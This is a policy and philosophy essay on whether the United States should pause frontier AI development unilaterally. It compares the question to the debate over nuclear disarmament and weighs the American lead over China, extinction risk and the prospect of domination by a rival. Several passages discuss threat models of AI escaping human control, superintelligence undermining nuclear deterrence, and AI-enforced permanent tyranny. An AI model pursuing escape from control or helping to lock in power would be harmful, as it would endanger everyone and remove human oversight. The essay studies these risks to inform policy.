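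Whether the United States would keep its lead through a short pause depends heavily on how large that lead is at the start. After a six-month halt, it would still be three months ahead if it had started nine months ahead, but two months behind if it had started only four months ahead. Both starting leads fall within the range of current estimates, so a government that wanted to stay ahead through a six-month trial would need good intelligence about the size of its lead.

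The three-year figures are much less reliable than the others, because over three years China might solve part of its chip shortage, or AI might take over so much AI research that nobody's rate of progress stays constant. If progress accelerates everywhere, a seven-month lead will also mean a larger gap in capability than it does today.

ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, but the policies it examines are milder than a halt. One limits the computing power or automated research that companies may use, and the other makes companies hold back finished models for longer. By the conversion above, halving American developers' computing power would shorten their lead by a little over three months in total, if they then kept growing as fast as their rivals. A complete halt would shorten it by that much every three months.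 The conclusion therefore supports pacing and perhaps a short pause, but not an open-ended one.

### Military, economic and political losses

The military loss depends on how armed forces use AI as well as on who has the best model. The Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) puts Chinese systems three to twelve months behind and judges them good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Their energy use and slow responses have so far kept them from wide military deployment. For tasks like these, a country may gain more from reliable systems that soldiers know how to use than from models that are a few months more advanced.

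According to Astral Codex Ten, China accepts models one or two years behind the American ones and hopes to win by putting them into drones, missile targeting and robots sooner. If this strategy is sound, having the most advanced models matters less to military power than American officials assume, and the United States could use a pause to catch up in deployment. But if the next models are superintelligent, the strategy fails, and catching up in deployment would not make up for falling behind at the frontier.

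Cyber defence is more exposed to a pause. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as the first model to raise serious national security concerns and reports that observers expect China to match it within months. While the United States leads, its defenders can search their own software with a better model than an attacker from a rival state is likely to have. A seven-month pause would end that head start. Defenders could fix many flaws beforehand with existing models, but they would face new Chinese models without new ones of their own.

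Forecasts that treat AI as an ordinary technology imply a modest economic loss from a short pause. The International Monetary Fund predicts that AI could raise American output by as much as 5.4 percent over a decade, according to the column in Mint. If that gain arrived evenly and all of it depended on new frontier models, a year's delay would leave output about half a percent lower than without the pause. The actual loss should be smaller, since businesses are still learning to use existing models. Such forecasts are not much use for superintelligence, because the gains could be far larger.

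Investors might suffer more than the economy as a whole. Nvidia lost almost 600 billion dollars in value in a day when DeepSeek surprised the market in early 2025, and news that American companies had to stop developing frontier models could be a bigger shock. The revenue those companies lost would not necessarily go to China, and ChinaTalk doubts that it would. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, and an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence thinks the Chinese industry may stay unprofitable until 2030.

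Chinese developers are doing better at winning users. On one marketplace, their models sell for as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American ones, according to *Red Lines*. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and it describes giving the models away as a strategy to make the world dependent on them. It compares them to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. Removing that equipment later cost the public billions of dollars.

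This kind of dependence could affect international rules. Mazarr (2026) argues in *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* that the country whose inventions become the global default gains great influence over what comes next. A long pause would give foreign governments and companies another reason to build on Chinese models, and they might then come to favor Chinese standards.

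However, a pause would not be the main cause. The committee blames cost, ease of customization and the lack of a competitive American open-weight model, and all three factors are present without a pause. During a pause, an American developer could still release a cheap open-weight model without training beyond the frontier. That model would compete with Chinese models on price, though it would carry the usual risk of misuse.

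### The freedom to slow down later

The researcher Carl Shulman worries that an early unilateral pause would use up lead the country will need later. He expects that a closer race between countries as the world approaches superintelligence would leave the leader less time to spend on safety before a rival catches up. An American pause without a firm agreement would make the race closer, which would increase the risk of catastrophe as well as weaken the country's strategic position.

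Shulman supports international agreements and thinks governments should be able to stop their own companies from racing recklessly. But he expects a government facing foreign competition to need far more conviction to do so. He therefore warns against intermediate steps that make a global agreement only slightly more likely and make matters much worse if there is no agreement.

Critics have described three ways an early pause might not tighten the race. The rival might gain a lead so large that it had more slack than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause as well. Or it might slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Shulman accepts that all three are possible but finds the first two less likely. He sees some truth in the third, but still expects the gap to close overall and the slowing to come mostly in the early stages,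 when it helps less.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US gives more weight to how much other countries copy American research. Speaking for herself, not her organisation, she thinks a unilateral pause would make the world safer than no pause because it would slow those countries down. She has endorsed pausing first more clearly than most well-known advocates of a pause.

The table of pause lengths suggests that Shulman's worry is most serious for a pause of six months to a year, because the race would be tightest if the country then restarted and neither side had used the time to agree on anything. A six-month halt leaves the United States a lead of about a month, and a one-year halt leaves the two countries within five months of each other. A three-year halt would put China further ahead than the United States is now, which would give China room to slow down. The risk from a longer pause therefore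 depends on whether China would use its lead to be more cautious.

Amodei relies on the same idea of slack when he writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over China, and that they should keep this lead as large as possible. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, but they implied that a bigger lead is always better. Qian thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological, because people who fear losing to China keep finding new evidence that it is catching up, which makes "get ahead first" a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

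A lead has no safety value of this kind if nobody intends to use it for safety. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has said that the United States is six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Someone who holds that view would not give up months for caution, now or later. Trump has likewise given the American lead as his reason for not slowing down, and an administration that thinks this way is unlikely to use the lead to make time for safety research.

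Shulman's argument and this reply differ over how likely the government is to use a saved month for caution later. Suppose that a month of caution just before superintelligence would do as much good as three months of caution today. Saving the month is then better only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the government will later use it for caution. If a late month is worth ten early ones, the chance need only exceed one in ten. The chance would be higher under a law that committed the government to a later pause than under a general intention to be careful. The saved month may also be lost before anyone can use it, because rivals can narrow the gap by their own efforts.

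### Whether the first to superintelligence wins everything

Being a few months behind would matter much more if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive advantage. Bostrom, who coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", defines it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Amodei refers to "robust military superiority" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, refers to a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *Situational Awareness* (2024).

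The case for expecting such an advantage starts from recursive self-improvement. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, their owner can run many fast copies to develop better systems, then use those systems to advance weapons, manufacturing and the rest of science. A lead of a few months could then grow into a technological lead of decades. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the advantage the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, and he thinks it could be enough to disable an enemy's nuclear forces. On the figures above, a three-year pause would give China a lead of that length.

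Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates claims that people making this argument tend to conflate. An AI that confers world domination may be possible in principle, yet a particular country may not be able to build one soon enough. Even if it can, starting a race to build one may provoke a rival into joining the race or attacking pre-emptively. A government that fears a Chinese victory is relying on the practical claim about timing, and most of the evidence offered for that claim is an argument about what self-improving AI might do.

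Mateusz also doubts that great superiority is enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Modern states have not established friendly contact with the people of North Sentinel Island, who have stone-age technology. The island example proves little, as Mateusz partly concedes, because nobody has much to gain there. The wars are better evidence, but they show the limits of a power that wants to win by morally acceptable means. A rival willing to kill or terrorise on a larger scale might need a smaller advantage. These examples therefore give Americans less reassurance about a Chinese victory than they give the Chinese about an American one.

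Timing is another reason for doubt. A commenter on Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that a leader whose AI is a million times more capable may still be only a few months ahead. If the follower starts improving its AI a few months later but improves it faster, it wins. The outcome depends on whether the leader can use those months to stop others from following, for example by buying up the world's supply of chips. A government could attempt far more drastic measures than a company, including sabotage, but new weapons and factories take time to build even with perfect designs.

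In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. They argue that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and that cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits expected from racing.

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that if superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, that is a reason not to race. As Mateusz summarises the report, it accepts this premise for the sake of argument and assumes that states know about the advantage and act rationally. A state that expects to lose the race then has a strong reason to attack before its rival finishes. Both sides also have reason to cut corners on safety, and the winner's government and its developers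 may end up with more power than a democracy can survive.

This argument counts against racing, but it does not show that a unilateral pause is safe. If superintelligence is decisive, a paused United States would have the same reason to attack a Chinese programme close to success, though China would have less reason to attack the United States during the pause. The danger of war would therefore return later under an unconditional pause, unless the United States accepted defeat or resumed in time. If superintelligence is not decisive, the United States has less reason to attack and loses less by pausing.

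The essay on Strange Loop Canon argues that if AI stays an ordinary technology, losing the race means becoming like Europe, which "is not that bad", but if AI is godlike, the loss is permanent. People who expect a godlike AI usually also expect it to be hard to control, so the belief that makes the strategic loss enormous also tends to raise their estimate of the risk from racing. An adviser who uses that belief only to oppose a pause leaves out this added risk. Mateusz also points out that an AI could be capable of overthrowing human civilisation but not of securing victory for any country, in which case racing would bring the danger without any strategic gain.

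### What a pausing country keeps

Existing models stay in use during a pause, so for some years a country could gain a good deal by using them better. The Decoder notes that nobody yet knows how much current models raise productivity, partly because businesses have no reliable way to measure it.

A country that pauses training keeps its chips. If the American lead comes mostly from computing power, the United States would still have most of what put it ahead after a year's pause. Once it restarted, it could study Chinese models as Chinese developers now study American ones, and it would tend to regain ground, though nobody knows how quickly. Its stock of chips would shrink relative to China's if American companies stopped buying new ones and China did not. Regaining ground would also matter less if China built superintelligence before the United States had caught up.

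Export controls protect this advantage, and relaxing them could shorten the American lead more than a pause would. According to Astral Codex Ten, a proposal to sell advanced chips to China would have cut the American advantage in new computing power from 10–30 times to about two times. By the rough conversion used here, a fall from 16 times to two is three doublings, or almost ten months of lead. That is more than the United States would lose in a six-month pause, and more than the whole measured gap. A politician who opposes even a short pause because every month counts should oppose such sales at least as strongly.

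Nuclear weapons are the pausing country's last protection. A rival with better AI could outcompete and outmanoeuvre it, but would still risk destruction if it attacked. This protection holds as long as the rival cannot find the country's submarines, intercept its missiles or disable the systems that control them. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could do these things, deterrence would fail when the country most needs it. Otherwise, a country that falls behind loses wealth and influence but can still defend its independence.

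## Weighing extinction against domination by a rival

A country that pauses alone accepts a higher chance of living under a rival's power in return for a lower chance of extinction. How much extra risk of domination it should accept depends on L, the share of the future's value that is lost if the rival ends up ahead. The pause is worthwhile if, for each percentage point of extinction risk it removes, it adds fewer than 1 ÷ L points to the probability that humanity survives with the rival ahead. That limit is 20 points if L is 0.05, a little over three if L is 0.3, and one if L is 1.

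Philosophers considered a very similar trade-off in the early 1980s, when they debated whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

### The case for disarming alone

The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued in "Missiles and Morals" (1982) that utilitarian reasoning, which judges policies by their total consequences, condemns nuclear deterrence. His "Immoral Risks" (1985) restates the argument as a comparison between two wars. While both superpowers have nuclear weapons, a nuclear war would probably be two-sided. If the United States disarmed, the most likely nuclear war would be a one-sided attack on it. Lackey estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least 15 times as many casualties as the one-sided attack.

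If lives are the main measure, deterrence is the better policy only if it makes a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack would be after disarmament. If a disarmed United States faced a 30 percent chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 2 percent. Lackey did not believe deterrence was that much safer.

This calculation counts only deaths, but many people feared that the Soviet Union would use nuclear blackmail to dominate a disarmed America. McMahan's *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) covers that risk too. Its main premises are that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for nearly everyone, including future generations; that deterrence carries a significant risk of war within about 30 years; and that unilateral disarmament would not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered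 the chance of war. McMahan concludes that unilateral disarmament is better than the existing policy, unless its other bad effects are large enough to change the result. He leaves open whether a third policy, such as keeping a very small arsenal, would be better than both.

Under the premise about probabilities, disarmament adds roughly one percentage point to the chance of domination for each point it takes off the chance of war. At that rate, the argument succeeds for any L below 1, and by a wide margin if L is low. But the premise holds only if disarmament is fairly safe, as McMahan thought it was. He argued that the United States could rearm if threatened, that other countries might build arsenals of their own in response to Soviet aggression, and that the Soviet Union would struggle to govern a large and hostile population. He also thought conventional forces could still defend American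 territory and help defend Western Europe.

He points out that most people who lived under Soviet rule found their lives worth living. Some Westerners might have preferred death, but they could still have chosen it under Soviet domination, whereas a nuclear war would have killed people who preferred to live. He adds that for many people in countries outside the conflict, a Soviet-dominated world might have been no worse than the one they had, since American governments had shown little more concern for the rights of people in their client states than Soviet leaders had. A government that cares only about its own citizens will therefore choose a higher L than one that counts everybody.

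### Kavka's rule and the replies to Lackey

Gregory Kavka had already described the choice in a 1980 paper as one between a smaller risk of a graver disaster and a greater risk of a lesser one. He thought that neither expected value nor maximin, the rule of picking the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, could plausibly settle it. Under his disaster avoidance principle, someone who can rank the disasters and their probabilities but cannot measure them reliably should minimise the chance that any disaster happens. Kavka believed that deterrence offered the better chance of avoiding both nuclear war and Soviet domination, so he judged it permissible. In "Doubts about Unilateral Nuclear Disarmament" (1983), he disputed Lackey's conclusion.

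McMahan replies that rankings alone may not be enough to determine which policy is safer. Suppose deterrence carries a 10 percent chance of war and a 5 percent chance of domination, while disarmament carries a 1 percent chance of war and a 12 percent chance of domination. Domination after disarming is more likely than war under deterrence, as Kavka assumed, yet the total chance of disaster is 15 percent under deterrence and 13 percent after disarming. To rule out such cases without numbers, Kavka must also assume that war after disarming is at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

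Kavka's principle is a serious objection to the case for an open-ended pause on frontier AI. In the earlier example, racing carries a 25 percent risk of extinction and an 80 percent chance of leading if humanity survives, so the total chance of either extinction or a rival's victory is 40 percent. If a pause lowers the extinction risk to 10 percent but leaves only a 30 percent chance of leading if humanity survives, the total rises to 73 percent, and Kavka's rule favours racing. Expected value favours the pause as long as L is below about 0.31, because the pause raises the risk of domination by 48 percentage points and lowers the risk of extinction by 15.

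A pause that uses up only part of the lead can also pass Kavka's test. If it lowers the extinction risk to 15 percent and the chance of leading to 75 percent, the total chance of disaster falls to about 36 percent. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster, and who distrusts every number in the debate, could still support a short pause for this reason.

Both philosophers qualified their positions. Kavka accepted that if nuclear war under deterrence is likely, avoiding disaster becomes "a rather forlorn hope" and limiting its severity matters more. By that standard, a government that puts the risk from racing at 50 percent should not rely on his principle. McMahan accepted that deterrence might be the reasonable choice if disarming made domination almost certain, even if the trade in probabilities looked fair. An American government would be in that position if it expected an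 unconditional stop to give China a permanent and crushing lead.

Russell Hardin's "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament" (1983) examines the strategic problem among nuclear powers, each of which would like to be the only one left with nuclear weapons and so has a reason to wait for the others to disarm. Hardin also objected to McMahan that the Soviet Union might attack a disarmed United States to stop it from rearming, or might feel free to strike China. McMahan answered that preventing rearmament would mean destroying every American reactor, which would spread fallout around the world. He also argued that fear of damage to its reputation restrained Moscow from attacking China more than fear of American retaliation did. A rival could similarly consider attacking American data centres to stop a paused United States from restarting AI development, but the United States would still have nuclear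 weapons to deter it.

In *Disarmament Revisited*, a reply to both Kavka and Hardin, Lackey (1983) objected that Kavka had treated giving up nuclear weapons as giving up every means of defence. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by assuming that a country that pauses development also disarms.

Lackey thought people had to compare probabilities even under uncertainty. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had argued that the aftermath of a nuclear war would be out of proportion to any political goal, so the risks of deterrence outweighed the risks of abandoning it. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, agreed with much of Kenny's criticism of nuclear strategy but found this argument incomplete. Defenders of deterrence claimed that nuclear war was very unlikely with it and that a Soviet attack was almost certain without it. If they were right, the horror of nuclear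 war was a reason to keep the weapons. Lackey preferred to argue that their estimates were false. Years later, Lackey wrote that the people who ran the deterrence establishment had no rational grounds for believing the probabilities were as low as they thought.

The same demand applies to AI: an official who calls the danger remote owes the public some grounds for the number.

### How AI differs from the bomb

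The analogy between nuclear disarmament and an AI pause fails where Lackey's argument is strongest. If a country gives up its nuclear weapons, it cannot retaliate, so a nuclear war would kill far fewer people. An AI that escapes human control would be equally dangerous whether Americans or Chinese had built it, so a pause would not bring the fifteenfold reduction in casualties that favours disarmament. It could save lives only by making the catastrophe less likely.

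Nuclear disarmament by one side could also make the other less likely to attack. McMahan argued that the Soviet Union would have no defensive reason to strike a country that could not strike first, and that reassuring it would reduce the fears most likely to cause a war. The Chinese government might feel safer and hurry less if the United States paused frontier AI development, but even unhurried developers could lose control of a system by misjudging what they had built. Nuclear war, by contrast, requires somebody to launch a weapon, even if by mistake.

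Pausing AI is less dangerous than nuclear disarmament in one respect, because a country that pauses keeps the weapons that deter a nuclear attack. Lackey and McMahan proposed that the United States give those weapons up.

The dangers also fall on different people. Rendall (2007) argues in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* that a small annual risk of nuclear war lets each generation enjoy the peace and leave the danger to its descendants. At 1 percent a year, the chance of war passes 50 percent after 69 years. The people who decide whether to race to superintelligence would probably live to see the result, so they cannot assume, as the builders of nuclear arsenals could, that the harm will fall on somebody else. If they are wrong, their descendants will also lose everything.

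Rendall nonetheless does not recommend complete disarmament under present conditions. States cannot reliably commit not to rearm during a conflict, and a failed attempt to disarm could make catastrophic war more likely. He proposes instead that Russia and the United States cut their arsenals, possibly to about 200 warheads each. McMahan likewise thought that a move to a minimal arsenal should come first, because the Soviet reaction would be evidence of what would follow full disarmament. A short conditional pause on AI is appealing for the same reason, since rivals' reactions would be evidence of what would follow a longer pause.

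Some philosophers would give the worst outcome extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for doing so: ambiguity-aversion, which means deciding as if uncertain probabilities were unfavourable, and risk-avoidance, which means paying more attention to bad scenarios even when the probabilities are known. In the nuclear debate, these attitudes could support disarming, because the worst war was possible only while both sides had weapons. But extinction from AI can happen whether or not one country pauses, so someone averse to ambiguity must be pessimistic about both policies and may fear that a pause achieves nothing. Risk-avoidance supports a pause more clearly, but only if the pause makes extinction less likely.

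### What future generations add

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argues that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, although most people think the reverse. His reason is that the Earth would stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If one percent survived, they could eventually rebuild, so the war that killed everyone would also prevent almost all of human history.

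Comparing domination with extinction changes the value of L more than any detail about life in Beijing or Washington does. If domination lasts a century and humanity then recovers, it removes a small part of the value of a very long future. The table is based on the assumptions that domination removes 30 percent of the value of life while it lasts and that each year of the future counts equally.

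| Whose lives count, and how long domination lasts | L |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive, who live under it until they die | 0.3 |
| Everyone over the next 10,000 years; it lasts 100 years | 0.003 |
| Everyone over the next 10,000 years; one chance in ten that it never ends, otherwise 100 years | About 0.03 |
| Everyone over the next 10,000 years; it certainly never ends | 0.3 |

In the third case, almost all of the loss comes from the one-in-ten chance that the rival's rule is permanent. So if future generations count, a government that wants to defend a high L has to show that a rival's rule would last.

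One might object that people who never exist cannot lose anything. On this view, extinction is terrible for the eight billion people it kills but does not harm their unborn descendants, while domination would harm the descendants who live under it. McMahan uses an argument of Parfit's against the claim that domination would harm these descendants. If the Soviet Union had come to dominate the world, people would have met different partners and had children at different times. After a few generations, nobody would be alive who would have existed otherwise. If those people had lives worth living, domination would not have made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born.

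A reason to spare future people from domination must then be impersonal, that is, one that does not depend on making any particular person better off. But if impersonal reasons count, McMahan argues, it must matter more that future people with worthwhile lives exist at all than that they be spared domination. Extinction, he adds, would also end the development of human culture and deprive many present activities of their meaning. He also argues that since it would be wrong to create someone whose life was bound to be miserable, there must be some reason to create people whose lives would be good.

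That last step is the most disputed. It could imply that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. McMahan avoids this by giving quality of life priority over numbers, so that below a certain level no increase in population can make up for a further decline in quality. The same priority strengthens the case for fearing tyranny. If a rival's rule permanently pushed quality of life below that level, no number of extra lives would compensate, and L could be very high.

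#### Long delays for small reductions in risk

Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that if a mature civilisation could settle other galaxies and support enormous numbers of good lives, each year of delay in reaching that future wastes a great deal. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom concludes that, for a utilitarian, lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years (one percent of a billion).

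An exchange rate of this kind does not show that a delay reduces the risk. If humanity as a whole stopped for ten years and used them for safety research, even a small benefit would far outweigh the delay. But if only one country stops, its rival may build the same dangerous system a few months later. If the risk is then no lower, the pause has no expected benefit, however large the future is, and if the rival is more reckless, a larger future makes the expected loss greater.

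A unilateral pause also hardly delays humanity's expansion into space. It may change who directs that expansion, and this is the downside to compare with the benefit. If the change makes a permanent difference to how good the future is, the size of the future cancels out, as in the earlier calculation. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a mutual pause much more strongly than a unilateral one.

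*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay from 2023, questions Bostrom's argument because it assumes that twice as many resources are twice as good, that replacing everybody alive with a different civilisation would be no moral loss, that future lives count as much as present ones, and that a long delay would not change the value of the civilisation that eventually spreads. The last assumption is the weakest, since culture and evolution could change human values beyond recognition over a million years. Someone who thinks human values are so fragile that an AI would easily fail to acquire them should expect a long delay to damage them too. This objection counts against delays of millions of years but has little force against a pause of six months or three years.

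### Whether a tyranny could be permanent

McMahan could assume that Soviet domination would not last forever, and the Soviet Union itself did not last. That assumption would be false if a rival used AI to make its rule permanent. A lasting worldwide tyranny could destroy most of the future's value without killing anyone.

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote the best-known defence of this fear, "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008). Some totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended because they lost wars, and others partly because their founders died and successors such as Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping relaxed the system. Their subjects and officials could also see that people in freer countries lived better. Caplan argues that technology might remove these weaknesses by lengthening leaders' lives and identifying disloyal people early, and that a world state would leave no freer country for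 comparison. He thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for a thousand more. His estimate falls to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not decline, and rises to 25 percent if only one country remains. He presents these as rough personal guesses, but the 250-fold difference shows that he thinks the number of independent countries matters most. A Chinese lead in AI would be far more dangerous if it led to a single world government than if it left the United States, India and Europe independent.

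Advanced AI could strengthen a tyranny in ways that were unavailable to the totalitarian regimes Caplan studied. Every dictator has needed soldiers, police and officials, and many fell when those people refused orders. AI systems could do the same jobs without ageing, defecting or sympathising with protesters. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that an institution strong enough to prevent outside interference could store its goals digitally, keep many copies to correct errors, and have AI systems pursue those goals for millions of years.

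This is a claim about what would be possible. To be permanent, a regime would also have to reduce its yearly chance of collapse almost to zero and keep it there. Rendall's arithmetic about nuclear peace also applies to tyrannies. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has about an even chance of falling within 69 years, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand. It could fall to a coup, a quarrel among its rulers or a failure in the AI systems it depends on.

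The difficulty of controlling AI offers only limited reassurance about permanent tyranny. A dictator who cannot control superintelligence cannot use it to rule forever, but that future probably ends in extinction and already counts towards R or R′. L concerns only the futures in which humanity survives, and in many of those somebody has learned to make powerful AI obey, which a permanent tyranny needs.

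#### Whether it matters who leads

A rival's victory would lead to permanent world tyranny only if the rival gained a decisive advantage, used it to rule other countries, and then kept power indefinitely. If each of these steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the probability of all three would be one in eight. An adviser who fears this outcome should estimate the probability of each step, because people easily accept a whole story when every part sounds plausible.

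The country's own victory might also end in tyranny, so L depends on the difference between the chance of tyranny if the rival wins and the chance if the country wins. The next table is based on the assumptions that permanent tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction and that no other difference between a Chinese and an American lead matters. R and R′ must then refer to extinction alone.

| Chance of permanent tyranny if the rival leads | L if the chance is 5% when the country itself leads | L if it is 15% |
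|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.41 |

In the worked example with a 25 percent risk from racing, no open-ended pause was worthwhile once L exceeded about 0.45. An American who sees a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny at home would have to see about a 48 percent chance of it under a Chinese lead for the fear of tyranny alone to raise L that high. Even a 20 percent chance would leave room for a pause that removed a large share of the extinction risk.

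There are good reasons to think the chance is higher for China. It is a one-party state that censors political speech and has no independent courts or competitive elections that could remove its leader. The United States protects political speech and has such courts and elections, but these checks depend on people's cooperation. Courts need officials who obey them, and elections matter because a government cannot function against the will of too many citizens. A president or company chief executive who controlled superintelligence could do without that cooperation. The pressure of a race could also give the winner emergency powers and secret programmes shortly before it gained the means to keep them.

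So the two countries do differ today, but nobody knows how much of that difference would survive a victory. People in other countries have further reason to doubt that an American victory would protect them, because they do not vote in American elections. A Chinese official who feared permanent American domination could swap the two countries in the table and use it to argue against a Chinese pause.

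Domination could also conceivably be worse than extinction. McMahan's point that dominated people remain free to choose death would fail if a ruler could prevent them from doing so, or kept vast numbers of people in misery. L could then exceed 1. But a government cannot treat this as the typical result of a rival's lead without evidence that the rival would want such a world. An uncontrolled AI could conceivably create such a world too, and that possibility would count against racing.

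#### Tyranny from the pause itself

A pause could lead to oppression too. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that the cost of training a powerful model would keep falling during the ban. The price of computing has halved roughly every two to three years, and one estimate for image-recognition systems found that better methods halved the computing power needed about every nine months. Eventually a small group could train dangerous AI cheaply, and preventing this everywhere would require intrusive surveillance and perhaps a world government. On the essay's account, the habits of a police state could outlast the ban, as political differences between eastern and western Germany persisted after reunification.

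The essay accepts that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, so its author considers tyranny less bad than extinction. In 2023, the author did not think the evidence for a catastrophe was strong enough to justify risking tyranny, partly because GPT-4 seemed to understand ordinary morality well. The breach at Hugging Face has since made that less reassuring.

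The objection concerns a ban that has to hold everywhere for decades. A country that pauses alone only has to police its own developers, and for a year or two it can do so by watching large data centres. Governments already restrict nuclear material without monitoring every citizen. If one country enforced a pause on the rest of the world, that would be much closer to the danger described in the essay, because the country would need the intelligence to find foreign projects and the power to destroy them.

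### People who would die during a delay

Unlike "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence leaves aside future generations and considers what would be best for people now alive. It puts the number of deaths at about 170,000 a day. Since everyone now alive will die of something, Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. The usual comparison is Russian roulette, which suggests a healthy person taking a pointless risk.

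The two papers don't contradict each other. "Astronomical Waste" already accepted that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about existing people. On the utilitarian view in that 2003 paper, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. The same reduction is worth a delay of less than two years if only people now alive count, superintelligence would end nearly all deaths, and launching it immediately carries a 25 percent risk. This is because about 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, and three-quarters of those deaths would be preventable in expectation.

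Even on this view, a short pause can be easy to justify. If an American halt delayed superintelligence by seven months, about 36 million people would die in that time. To offset the deaths that an immediate launch could have been expected to prevent, the pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about a third of a percentage point, and an effective pause might lower it by several points.

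Bostrom concludes that, under many of the assumptions he tries, the best course is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is a milder conclusion than the comparison with surgery suggests. This resembles a pause that uses up a lead over rivals, and differs greatly from an immediate, open-ended stop. He gives more weight to speed if society owes special concern to the worst off, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait.

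Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, called the paper "highly disappointing". One objection is that it leaves out most of what is at stake in extinction. Many people would also give up some chance of living for centuries to improve the odds that their children, and humanity, survive. The calculation also depends on optimistic medical assumptions. If AI took 20 years after its launch to conquer ageing, or if a weaker and safer AI could find many of the same cures, a delay would cause fewer deaths.

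Bostrom's paper warns that a pause might come too early and discredit the idea, exempt military projects, or become a permanent ban. Critics also object to this list, replying that most of these risks describe a pause that fails and do not count against one that works. Their reply is convincing for a well-enforced global pause. It is weaker for a country acting alone, because development could continue abroad even if that country carried out its plan perfectly. If its government stopped private companies but exempted the armed forces, the most dangerous work would continue while people died waiting for medicines that the pause had delayed.

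## Whether a state may build what others will build anyway

Some people who want a country to stop think it is wrong to build something that may kill everyone, even if somebody else will build it anyway. This is a deontological argument, which treats some acts as wrong even when they would lead to the better result. If this argument succeeds, a government does not need to know how much risk would remain before it decides to stop.

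### The argument and Alexander's answer

In the reply to Alexander, Mowshowitz calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil". Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, however, and accepts that a cost-benefit analysis may sometimes favour building it anyway, as long as the wrongness weighs heavily in the analysis and nobody pretends that the act is innocent. Mowshowitz is less flexible about the excuse "if I don't do the evil thing, someone else will", and says that Alexander's parallel between working on frontier AI and using it amounts to this excuse. Mowshowitz also answers that one person's use has only a marginal economic effect.

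Alexander gives a fuller account of such rules in Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, which is about supporting AI companies. His model is the rule against assassinating elected leaders. He argues that a would-be assassin may be wrong about the consequences. Even one who is right should hold back, because far more people believe they can foresee the consequences than actually can, and a country is stable only if all of them refrain.

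Alexander then considers the principle that you should act as if everyone would follow your rule. This principle would require Ukraine to abolish its army, because there would be no more war if every country did so, even though it would be disastrous for Ukraine to do it alone. He instead proposes that you should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so far that you would be cooperating while your enemy defects. Because tens of thousands of people already work for AI companies, he thinks the norm against supporting them has broken down, and that it is therefore permissible to help the least irresponsible one.

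Alexander admits that this rule would also let someone become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be slightly less brutal than the other guards. He thinks that to refuse the job, you have to act as though everyone would follow your rule, but he cannot see how to accept that reasoning without also telling Ukraine to disarm.

But the two cases differ in a way that does not depend on what everyone else does. Ukrainian soldiers use force against an army that is attacking them, while the guard brutalises prisoners who have attacked nobody. A rule against doing deadly harm to innocent people forbids the guard's job and allows Ukraine to defend itself. It also counts against racing to superintelligence, which endangers innocent people in every country. Alexander could reply that nuclear deterrence endangers innocent people too, and that few people think a nuclear power must disarm alone.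 Anyone who accepts deterrence must accept that a large enough benefit can override the rule.

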